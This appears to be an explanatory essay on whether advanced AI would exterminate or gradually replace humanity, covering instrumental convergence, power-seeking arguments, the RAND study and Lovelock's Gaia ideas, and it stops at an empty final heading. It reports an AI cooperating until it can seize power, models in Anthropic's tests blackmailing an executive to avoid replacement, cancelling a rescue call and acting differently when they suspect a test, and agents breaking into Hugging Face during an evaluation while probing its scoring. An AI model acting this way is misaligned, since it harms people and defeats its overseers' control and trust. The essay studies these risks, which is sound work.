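# Would advanced AI exterminate humanity or gradually replace it?

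## What does it mean to ask whether AI would kill people or replace them?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or another loss from which humanity can never recover. The idea made headlines worldwide in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, objected that some signatories did not mean what most readers would understand by "extinction". People who worry about AI also give two quite different accounts of how the end would come.

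In the takeover story, a company builds an AI system far more capable than any person, but the system has aims that nobody meant to give it. It cooperates while people can still stop it, then seizes power, and everyone dies.

In the displacement story, AI replaces people gradually, without anyone planning it or voting for it. Firms hand work to AI because it costs less. Officials hand over decisions because the software makes fewer mistakes than they do, and people start getting their news, entertainment and much of their company from machines. After some decades, people own little, make few decisions and have nothing to offer that anyone needs.

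A *takeover* is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power against human wishes. In most accounts it takes between a few days and a few years, and the AI responsible is usually *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Gradual displacement* is the slow loss of human roles, resources and influence to AI systems, with no single seizure of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues examined one part of this, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and argued that it could happen without overtly hostile AI or any sudden leap in technology. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh made a similar distinction between "decisive" risks, which strike in one event, and "accumulative" risks, which build up from smaller harms.

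A prediction that AI will "replace" us may be about jobs or about the species. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps and puts both extermination and gradual replacement in a single "extinction doctrine", because both can end with humanity dead or permanently powerless. Its "replacement doctrine" is much milder. Supporters expect AI to do some or most of the tasks that people do now, while people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

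### Intention and speed

Asking whether AI would kill people or replace them mixes the question of whether anyone intends humanity to end with the question of how fast it would end. These are separate questions, since humanity could end slowly by design or quickly by accident.

An agent could kill people intentionally either as a *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, or for an *instrumental reason*, meaning that their deaths would serve some other goal. People could also die as a side effect of a plan that doesn't depend on their deaths. Or there may be no plan, only many separate decisions by firms, governments and AI systems, none of them intended to end humanity.

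When an AI's plan kills people, it is easy to mistake deaths that are a means for a side effect. A rough test is whether the plan would still succeed if everyone somehow survived it. The stock example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which Bostrom (2012) used in *The Superintelligent Will* to show how much an artificial mind's motives could differ from human ones. Torres describes such a system as killing people inadvertently, since it bears them no ill will and only has a use for the atoms in their bodies. By the test above, those deaths are a means, because the AI cannot take the atoms and leave the people alive. If it instead built so many factories that their heat ended farming, the deaths would be a side effect, and building somewhere else could prevent them. In that case the factories would have destroyed Earth's *habitability*, the conditions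 of temperature, air, water and food under which people and other carbon-based life can survive.

With speed added, there are eight combinations:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Killing is the aim** | A group that wants humanity gone uses AI to start a pandemic that nobody survives | An AI that wants an end to humanity persuades everyone to stop having children |
| **Killing is a means** | An AI kills everyone within a week and uses the atoms in their bodies | People or AI systems phase humanity out to free resources for artificial minds |
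| **Death is a side effect** | AI-run industry overheats the planet within a few years | The same industry spreads over centuries, taking farmland and fresh water as it goes |
| **No one chooses it** | A small fault cascades through tightly linked automated systems until food and power fail everywhere | Employers swap workers for AI until most people cannot pay for food |

The persuasion case comes from Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025). In it, a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, convinces everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Torres considers this unlikely and is generally sceptical of the argument that AI will kill everyone, but the example is useful because nobody in it has to die early. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, distinguishes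 "killing-extinction", which is roughly involuntary, from "dying-extinction", which people bring about by choosing not to have children. Torres's case can be both deliberate on the AI's side and, if the persuasion is honest, voluntary on the human side.

If people were honestly persuaded to stop having children, whether their extinction would also be bad depends on another of Torres's distinctions, between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the state that follows. Some philosophers, including Torres, think all the harm lies in the process, in the suffering and the lives cut short, so humanity would lose nothing in this case. Others count the missing generations as a further loss. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

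In a 2017 paper that Torres quotes, the philosopher Derek Shiller offered what he called a speculative argument for phasing humanity out as a means to an end. On this argument, we should engineer our own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial creatures with better lives.

The closest model in the literature for a fast catastrophe that no one chooses is a supply chain collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a highly optimised global supply chain in which a minor disruption sets off feedback loops and the whole system collapses, even though every component may have worked as its makers intended. This probably wouldn't cause extinction, because some people would still grow food. Overheating is a better candidate for a fast, unintended extinction because it could leave no refuge.

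If there is an intention to kill people, it need not be the AI's. Chin treats intent as one dimension of risk and the source of the risk (people, AI or a mixture) as another, so a group using AI to start a pandemic counts as an intentional human act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour by an AI system does not imply malevolence. It can result from a badly specified objective, misuse, or unsafe incentives inside the institutions that deploy the system.

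Speed matters mostly because it affects how much people can do in response. They would have almost no time to respond to an attack that is over in a week, but displacement over decades would leave them time to strike, vote and legislate. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for picturing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening and push back. This is a serious objection to the likelihood of the slow scenarios, though it does not make them incoherent. The objection is weaker if people welcome each step because that step, taken alone, leaves them better off.

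### Three outcomes

Intention and speed describe a route, and the same route can end in different places.

*Human extinction* is the death of every living human, with no descendants. A disaster that killed billions would not count if some people survived. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI-driven process that could wreck the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. Evidence that AI could cause enormous damage is therefore not enough to show that it could cause extinction.

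A second possibility is that people survive but permanently lose control. They might remain numerous and even prosperous, but they could no longer change what AI systems do with the world. For Sienicki and Sienicki, heavy reliance on machines does not count if people could realistically take decisions back, and anyone who claims the loss of control is permanent has to explain why people could not regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki also include the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never rebuild enough of what they had. This differs from both loss of control and extinction.

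Then there is replacement by descendants or successors, and here Torres's vocabulary helps. Torres counts at least six kinds of extinction, of which three bear on AI:

- *Terminal extinction*: our species, *Homo sapiens*, dies out for good.
- *Final extinction*: it dies out and leaves no successors.
- *Normative extinction*: it has successors, but they lack something that they ought to have, such as consciousness.

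If genetic engineering produced a new species within a generation or two and the last unmodified people then died out, Torres would call that terminal extinction but not final extinction. Torres would say the same of a takeover in which a misaligned AI kills everyone, because the AI comes after humanity and so counts as a successor. If the AI only ever made paperclips, that would be normative extinction as well.

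The two cases differ in the plain sense of human extinction, because the engineered species descends from people and the paperclip maker does not. The paperclip maker leaves everyone dead, whatever one thinks of the AI. Some writers would nonetheless welcome *succession*, the replacement of humanity by AI that they regard as its heir. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Torres quotes, cheerfully concluded that the human race was in its last century and suggested ways to help the process along.

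Different definitions of "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Some philosophers use the word to mean *Homo sapiens* together with any successors of comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that, under this definition, our species could vanish without "human extinction" occurring, and that two people who both say they oppose human extinction could want opposite futures.

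Estimates of risk are loose in the same way. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of a more than 95% chance of annihilation. Ord's figure covers several outcomes, including extinction, so the two men's estimates for extinction alone must differ by at least as much as these figures do.

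Sienicki and Sienicki offer a way of keeping the books straight. Let C be an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation, and let E be any of their permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of control). Let Q be the chance of avoiding all of these once the catastrophe has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The product covers a violent takeover, and it depends on both the chance of the catastrophe and the chance of surviving it. The last term covers displacement without a catastrophe, and an analyst who leaves it out in effect assumes it is zero. The formula only organizes these possibilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it.

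### What would decide the matter

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which an agent can use to count grains of sand as readily as to cure disease. If the thesis is right, high intelligence would not guarantee that an AI saw killing people as wrong and refrained from it.

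The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom accepts some limits, such as that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motives, and he does not claim that every combination would be equally easy to build. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more directly, in the case of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots. It argues that these models learn human values together with human arguments from enormous quantities of human writing, so the probability that one would settle on a scheme like the paperclip maker's is zero. A probability of zero is hard to defend for every system that developers might train in future, but the objection rightly focuses on the goals that training tends to produce.

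The choice between the two stories then depends on a series of questions. The first is whether an AI with aims of its own would have a reason to kill people. Bostrom holds that almost any final goal would give it instrumental reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and people might stand in the way of both. The second is whether it would need the biosphere, all living things on Earth and the parts of the planet they inhabit. The British scientist James Lovelock argued that machines would at first have reasons of their own to keep Earth fit for carbon-based life. The third is whether it would need people to dig ore, run power stations and repair machines. As long as it did, killing everyone would be self-defeating. The fourth is whether, once it needed neither, sparing people would require so few resources that even a slight regard for them would be enough to save them. The last is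 whether displacement would end in death even if no AI ever set out to kill anybody, because people without income or power could not keep the land, food and energy they need to live.

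## Why would an AI that does not hate people kill them?

In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly that AI might kill everyone within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divided the danger into two cases. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, or they could lose control of it. In the first case, people have the motive to kill. The second is more puzzling, because an AI that doesn't hate people, and that nobody told to kill them, would seem to have no reason to do it.

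The usual answer is *instrumental convergence*, the argument that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same things as means to those goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas an agent can seek these things simply because they are useful, as people file tax returns to avoid trouble.

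Bostrom's list is similar. An agent that still exists next year can keep working towards its goal, and it is more likely to do so if it still has that goal. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources also help with most projects. He thinks there is no natural point at which an AI would have enough resources. Even if its only goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could use more resources to check that it had really made 32, then check again, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

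It takes several steps to get from here to everyone's death:

1. Developers build an AI that pursues goals over long periods and plans far better than people do.
2. Its final goals give no weight to whether people live.
3. Survival, resources and freedom from interference would help it achieve those goals, as they would help with almost any others.
4. It therefore tries to secure them.
5. People stand in the way, because they can switch the AI off, change its goals or build a competitor, and because they live on resources it could use.
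6. The AI is able to kill people, and doing so serves its goals better than leaving them alive.

Bostrom concludes that an AI that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would cooperate with people as long as it expected this to yield more digits than destroying them, and would turn on them if that expectation changed. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI would seek whatever would help it achieve its goals, and whether killing people would ever be its best option.

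### Fuel and rivals

In a short post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons why an AI would kill people. He considers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people and all other sentient life.

One reason is that people's bodies, and the things they need to live, are resources an AI could use. Living things store energy. Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he admits he has not checked the calculation for years. Space contains vastly more energy than Earth's plants and animals do, but Soares argues that an AI could harvest the biosphere as well as the sun, provided it got more energy out than it used for the harvest. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, Earth would freeze, which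 would kill people even if the AI did nothing to them directly.

The other reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to challenge the first even if people alone could not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them all for attempts to build a rival.

Killing people is a means to the AI's goal if it wants the matter in their bodies, as the paperclip maker does, and a side effect if it takes the sunlight or burns the crops. The AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence, but it could do this by taking away their computers instead. The threat of a rival is therefore a better reason to take the computers than to kill people, unless taking the computers is much more difficult.

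Soares also considers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. He answers that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their matter into anything more useful to us, and that the number of horses fell dramatically once we had cars. The remaining horses survive largely because some people like them. An AI that cared about people might likewise keep them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that sparing people would require so little of a powerful AI that even a very slight preference for their survival could be enough for it to spare them.

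### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the full case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Hiscott (2025) in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they argue that, by default, we would lose control of any superhuman AI we built. In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they argue that developers using current methods can neither predict nor shape what a superintelligence will ultimately want. It may end up wanting thousands or millions of strange things, and a world of happy, free, living people would not be the best way to get any of them.

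Yudkowsky and Soares give the threat of rivals more weight than the post does. A second superintelligence might take half the universe or destroy the first. The first AI doesn't control when people will build this rival, so it might have to act before it is ready. They add that a balance of power among several AIs would not remove the motive, because AIs that had already agreed to divide the resources would not want to divide them again with a newcomer.

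They also expect the AI to prefer a fast plan, other things being equal, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. This counts against Torres's story of an AI that persuades humanity to stop having children. The objection is good as long as people can still interfere, but a secure AI has much less reason to hurry because delay is much less risky.

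According to the website, an AI might not need to remove people's ability to build rivals if it became so strong that no future superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would always be possible, because some attacks may always take a lot of resources to defend against. An AI that did reach that position would no longer need to kill anyone for its own safety, so the case for extinction would depend on its demand for resources.

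A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Instrumental convergence doesn't settle any of them, because it is about what an AI would try to do if developers had already failed to give it the right goals.

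### Would an AI pursue whatever would help it?

*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a post about a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, reconstructs the case for existential risk from two premises. One is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. These premises imply only that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. Instrumental convergence is supposed to make this likely.

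*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, is the best-known attempt to prove that agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. Suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign values to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent does better by staying on in three cases out of four. Turner and colleagues proved general results like this for simplified environments with the right kind of symmetry. For at least half of the ways to shuffle any set of rewards among the outcomes, an optimal agent will keep more options open. They defined power as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and in these environments, keeping more options open tends to give an agent more power.

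The theorems apply to agents that already act optimally. They don't show that training will produce such an agent, or that the goals it learns will resemble a random draw. They also don't show that the agent would kill people, since it can often keep its options open without harming anyone.

Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them. The second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things. Gallow gives an example in *Instrumental Divergence* of how the first can be true and the second false. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much of his time and he might fail.

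People often reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow objects that a cost is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a pint of milk as soon as possible, stopping to amass resources would only delay the milk.

Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes we know nothing about its desires. Let W be a way the world could turn out, D(W) how strongly Sia desires it, and P_A(W) how probable W is if Sia does A. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

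EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P_A(W)

Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. For any two acts, Sia is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. If the values of D(W) are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the standard deviation of EU(A) is

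σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is σ if the act is certain to lead to one outcome. It is half as large if the act could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, because good and bad possibilities tend to cancel out. The uncertain act is therefore less likely to have an extreme expected utility, and Sia is less likely to choose that act. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

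So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards preserving its desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by making itself more intelligent, since it couldn't know what it would choose to do afterwards. He concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view that superintelligence is likely to lead to catastrophe.

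Others dispute even the claim that an AI would have reason to preserve its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning a goal, because it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate. This seems right about the agent after the change, but an agent that sees the change coming still has its old goal, and so has a reason to prevent the change.

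Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that Gallow is wrong to compare one act with another. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and 999 of them begin by gathering resources because resources make many things possible. If the agent's desires are random, each plan is equally likely to be best, so the chance that the best plan begins with gathering resources is 999 in 1,000. In an online exchange with critics who raised this kind of objection, Gallow answered that it matters how the agent makes decisions. A "resolute" agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" one predicts what it will want to do later and chooses its first step accordingly. He said he was not at all confident about what agents with random desires would do in the game they were discussing.

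The defenders are more convincing where resources do open up most of the available plans, and the bias Gallow identifies towards having more choices later also supports their case. But the argument is much stronger for gaining control than for killing. An AI that controls the power stations, factories and data centres already has nearly all the options that people could have denied it. Killing everyone would add few more, unless the AI needs the resources people live on or cannot keep them from interfering.

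An AI's desires might also include some concern for people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they place at least a little value on the welfare of people in other countries. An AI might want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. But states also hold back because other states would retaliate, and an AI with no equals would not face that threat.

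### Could an AI kill everyone?

Even an AI with a reason to kill everyone might be unable to. In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this possibility. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They counted only the death of the whole species as extinction, and they did not ask whether an AI would want to cause it.

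They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though a very high death rate would not be enough on its own. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors might eventually be able to rebuild the population. The AI's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

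Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, since people could move to places that remained habitable, even if only the poles. The team thought that deliberately heating the planet by much more powerful means could leave nowhere habitable, but the AI would have to carry out a vast industrial project and hide it from international monitors.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

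- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without human support, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse

The last of these depends on how long machines will need human workers. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, though it could do great damage if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems. Vermeer says it is not absurd to think AI could one day kill us all, and that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

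The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an advanced AI would not have to limit itself to these three threats, and that an AI that had already taken control could pursue survivors for as long as it liked. The second point is a strong reply to the argument from dispersal. Isolated communities can outlast a single disaster, but it is much harder to see how they would hold out indefinitely against an opponent that controlled the rest of the planet.

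RAND's first requirement is also too strict as a general rule. Vermeer says none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for the scenarios they chose. But in Soares's example of the frozen Earth, the AI has no objective of causing extinction. It wants the sun's energy, and taking that energy kills everyone. The RAND study therefore gives good reason to doubt that an AI could easily exterminate humanity in today's world, but much less reason to think people could survive an AI that had already remade the world for its own purposes.

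### What current systems do

Until recently, this argument was about hypothetical machines. In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 leading models from several developers. In the best-known experiment, the researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company and gave it a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair, but the researchers did not tell it to use this information.

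Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction separately, and found that either alone could be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but did not stop it.

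The researchers also built a more extreme scenario, which they acknowledged was contrived. The executive was trapped in a room where he would die without help, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to killing for an instrumental reason, because the models had no instruction to hurt the man but his death would prevent their replacement.

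There are good reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement and put the compromising information in plain view. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. The models may also have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. One result counts against that explanation, at least for Claude Opus 4. The model used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

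Anthropic has since reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail anyone in this evaluation. This suggests that training can remove the behaviour, which is consistent with Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted". The result is weaker evidence of how the models would behave outside a test, because newer models are often better at recognising tests, and Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it thought it was being tested.

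AI agents have also misbehaved outside fictional companies. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. This fits the general idea of instrumental convergence, because agents with a narrow task sought information and access that nobody had meant them to have. The breach gives no sign that they were trying to harm people.

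All of this is far from a wish to exterminate humanity, but the argument from instrumental convergence does not require such a wish. According to the argument, a system with a goal will sometimes treat people as obstacles, and some models did so when researchers gave them a goal, an obstacle and a way to remove it. But an AI that blackmails an executive to avoid being replaced needs that executive alive, because only he can cancel the replacement. It also runs on computers that people power and repair, so it would soon stop working if everyone died.

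## Would machines need a living planet?

James Lovelock thought that machines would depend on a living planet as well as on the people who power and repair them. In *Novacene* (2019), written with the journalist Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that today's AI systems would give rise to beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He called them "cyborgs", although he meant beings built entirely from engineered materials. He did not expect them to make war on people, because he thought both would need the living planet to keep them cool.

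His argument has four steps:

1. The Sun gets hotter as it ages. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*, Lovelock put the increase at 20% over the past 3.5 billion years, which should have been enough to sterilise Earth.
2. Living things prevented this, largely by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and they still help to keep the planet cool.
3. Machines could not survive on an ocean planet that became too hot.
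4. Machines intelligent enough to understand this will protect the biosphere, and people along with it.

Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* gave the temperature limit as about 50 °C. The book's figure is 47 °C for the planet's average temperature, which is now about 15 °C. Computer chips can work at higher temperatures, so the limit comes from the oceans. Lovelock argued in *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, that warmer seas put more water vapour into the air, which traps heat and evaporates still more water. He thought this would become irreversible above 47 °C and Earth would end up like Venus. Along the way, the air at the surface might turn into steam so hot and dense that it dissolved rock, and no machine could survive that either.

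He thought it very unlikely that the whole planet would reach 47 °C in the imaginable future. He worried more immediately that a large asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might kill so many living things that the survivors could no longer remove enough carbon dioxide. A planet that was already warm would be less likely to recover, so he wanted people, and later machines, to cool the Earth as a precaution.

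### Gaia and Daisyworld

Lovelock's claim that living things keep Earth cool comes from *Gaia theory*, which he developed in the 1970s with the biologist Lynn Margulis. According to the theory, Earth's living things, rocks, air and oceans form a single system that keeps conditions suitable for life. Few scientists now dispute the weak version, that living things strongly affect the air and climate. The strong version, that they regulate the planet for their own benefit, is much more controversial.

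Lovelock's favourite evidence included the chalk cliffs of southern England, which are made of the shells of tiny sea creatures. The shells locked up carbon that would otherwise have been in the air as carbon dioxide. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) describes another possible mechanism, the CLAW hypothesis of 1987, in which living things supply particles on which cloud droplets form, and the clouds reflect sunlight. If the reduced sunlight harmed these organisms, there would be fewer of them and the effect would weaken.

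Critics objected that competing organisms could hardly cooperate to manage a planet. In 1983 Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a computer model of an imaginary planet where only black and white daisies grow. The key property of each daisy is its *albedo*, the share of sunlight it reflects. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* gives albedos of 0.25 for black daisies, 0.75 for white ones and 0.5 for bare ground.

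When the planet's star is dim, black daisies do better because they absorb more sunlight and stay warmer than their surroundings. As they spread, they darken the planet and warm it. Later the star brightens and the black daisies begin to overheat, so white daisies take their place and the planet reflects more light. The temperature changes much less than it would on a bare planet, even though nothing is deliberately regulating it. But if the star becomes too bright even for white daisies, they all die and the temperature jumps.

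Daisyworld shows that this kind of regulation is possible without planning, but not that Earth works the same way. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) describes it as a toy model not meant to represent real biospheres directly. Even in the model, the daisies moderate the temperature but don't keep it at the best value for growth. *Maximisation Principles and Daisyworld* adds a grey daisy with the same albedo as bare ground. At some levels of starlight, grey daisies replace all the others, and the regulation stops.

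Lovelock's broader evidence was that life has lasted about 3.5 billion years, although, as Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* explains, quite small changes in temperature or the saltiness of the sea could have ended it. Watson later suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate had stayed stable, so we would find ourselves on such a planet even if living things had done little to stabilise it. If he is right, Earth's long history gives machines much less reason to rely on living things to keep the planet cool.

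### Protection first, replacement later

Lovelock thought machines would need the biosphere only temporarily. In an extract from the book, which Nautilus published as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he wrote that they would need people and the rest of the organic world "initially at least". He hoped that organic life could enjoy "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. In the BBC Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he said the machines would probably want to keep things as they were "for a fair time".

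According to Powell, however, Lovelock thought the machines might later remake Earth to suit themselves, since they would not need oxygen or water. They might replace green plants with photovoltaic ones and grow trees that bore batteries instead of fruit. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock wrote, and he did not think the machines would grieve for us.

So Lovelock expected protection first and replacement afterwards. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* concentrates on the protection, but he also expected people to die eventually as a side effect of the machines' plans for the planet. How long the protection would last depends on how soon machines could cool Earth without living things.

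### Could mirrors do the same job?

A planet's temperature settles where the heat it gives off equals the sunlight it absorbs:

S(1 − A)/4 = σT⁴

S is the strength of the sunlight reaching Earth, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and A is the planet's albedo, about 0.3. T is its *emission temperature*, the temperature at which the planet as a whole radiates heat into space, and σ is a physical constant. The 4 on the left appears because a sphere has four times the surface area of the disc it presents to the Sun. With these values, T is about 255 kelvin, or −18 °C. The surface is about 33 °C warmer because greenhouse gases trap heat.

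By the formula used in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026), the Sun will be 1% brighter in about 120 million years. To keep T the same, 1.01 × (1 − A) must then equal 0.7, so the albedo A must rise from 0.300 to 0.307. Perfect mirrors covering 1% of Earth's surface, about five million square kilometres, would be enough if no air or cloud got in the way. In practice the builders would need more mirrors, but they would have more than a hundred million years to install them.

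Lovelock himself suggested mirrors and thought the machines could easily carry out such projects. This weakens his argument, because machines that could build the mirrors would no longer need forests and plankton to deal with a brighter Sun.

Earth also has a slow thermostat that doesn't depend entirely on life. Carbon dioxide from volcanoes dissolves in rain, which reacts with rock and washes the products into the sea. There they form calcium carbonate, much of it in shells, which sinks to the seafloor. A warmer climate speeds up these reactions, so they remove more carbon dioxide and cool the planet. Haqq-Misra and Wolf note that calcium carbonate would still reach the seafloor without living things, once enough of it had built up in the water. The cycle regulates carbon dioxide over about half a million years, which is far too slow to matter to an AI planning for the next few decades.

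The danger from the Sun is even more distant. In 1982 Lovelock and a colleague estimated that plants would run short of carbon dioxide in about 100 million years, and more recent estimates are much longer. Haqq-Misra and Wolf ran 29 simulations with a three-dimensional climate model for two extreme cases. If carbon dioxide stays at today's level, the average temperature reaches 50 °C in about 1.7 billion years. If the thermostat removes enough carbon dioxide to hold the temperature steady, plants run out of it in 1.35 to 1.84 billion years. Graham and colleagues (2024) used simpler climate calculations in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* and estimated that land plants could survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years. These dates are uncertain, and in another climate model the oceans start to boil away after about 1.1 billion years.

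It would seem even less urgent to Lovelock's machines. He expected them to think about 10,000 times faster than people, so a decade might feel to them like 100,000 years. In Discover's interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, he said that the time left would seem "an absolute eternity" to them and that they might not worry about it.

Over the next few decades, the brightening Sun gives an AI almost no reason to keep anything alive. Lovelock's point about accidents is a better reason. An AI that killed off the biosphere would be disrupting a climate system that nobody fully understands, and it couldn't easily restore what it had killed. Burning the world's forests would warm the planet by releasing their carbon, and would also remove a means of cooling it. A cautious AI would therefore wait until it understood the system or had a substitute ready. Until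 then it would have an instrumental reason to protect the biosphere, but that reason would weaken as its science and engineering improved.

### What machines need from air, water and temperature

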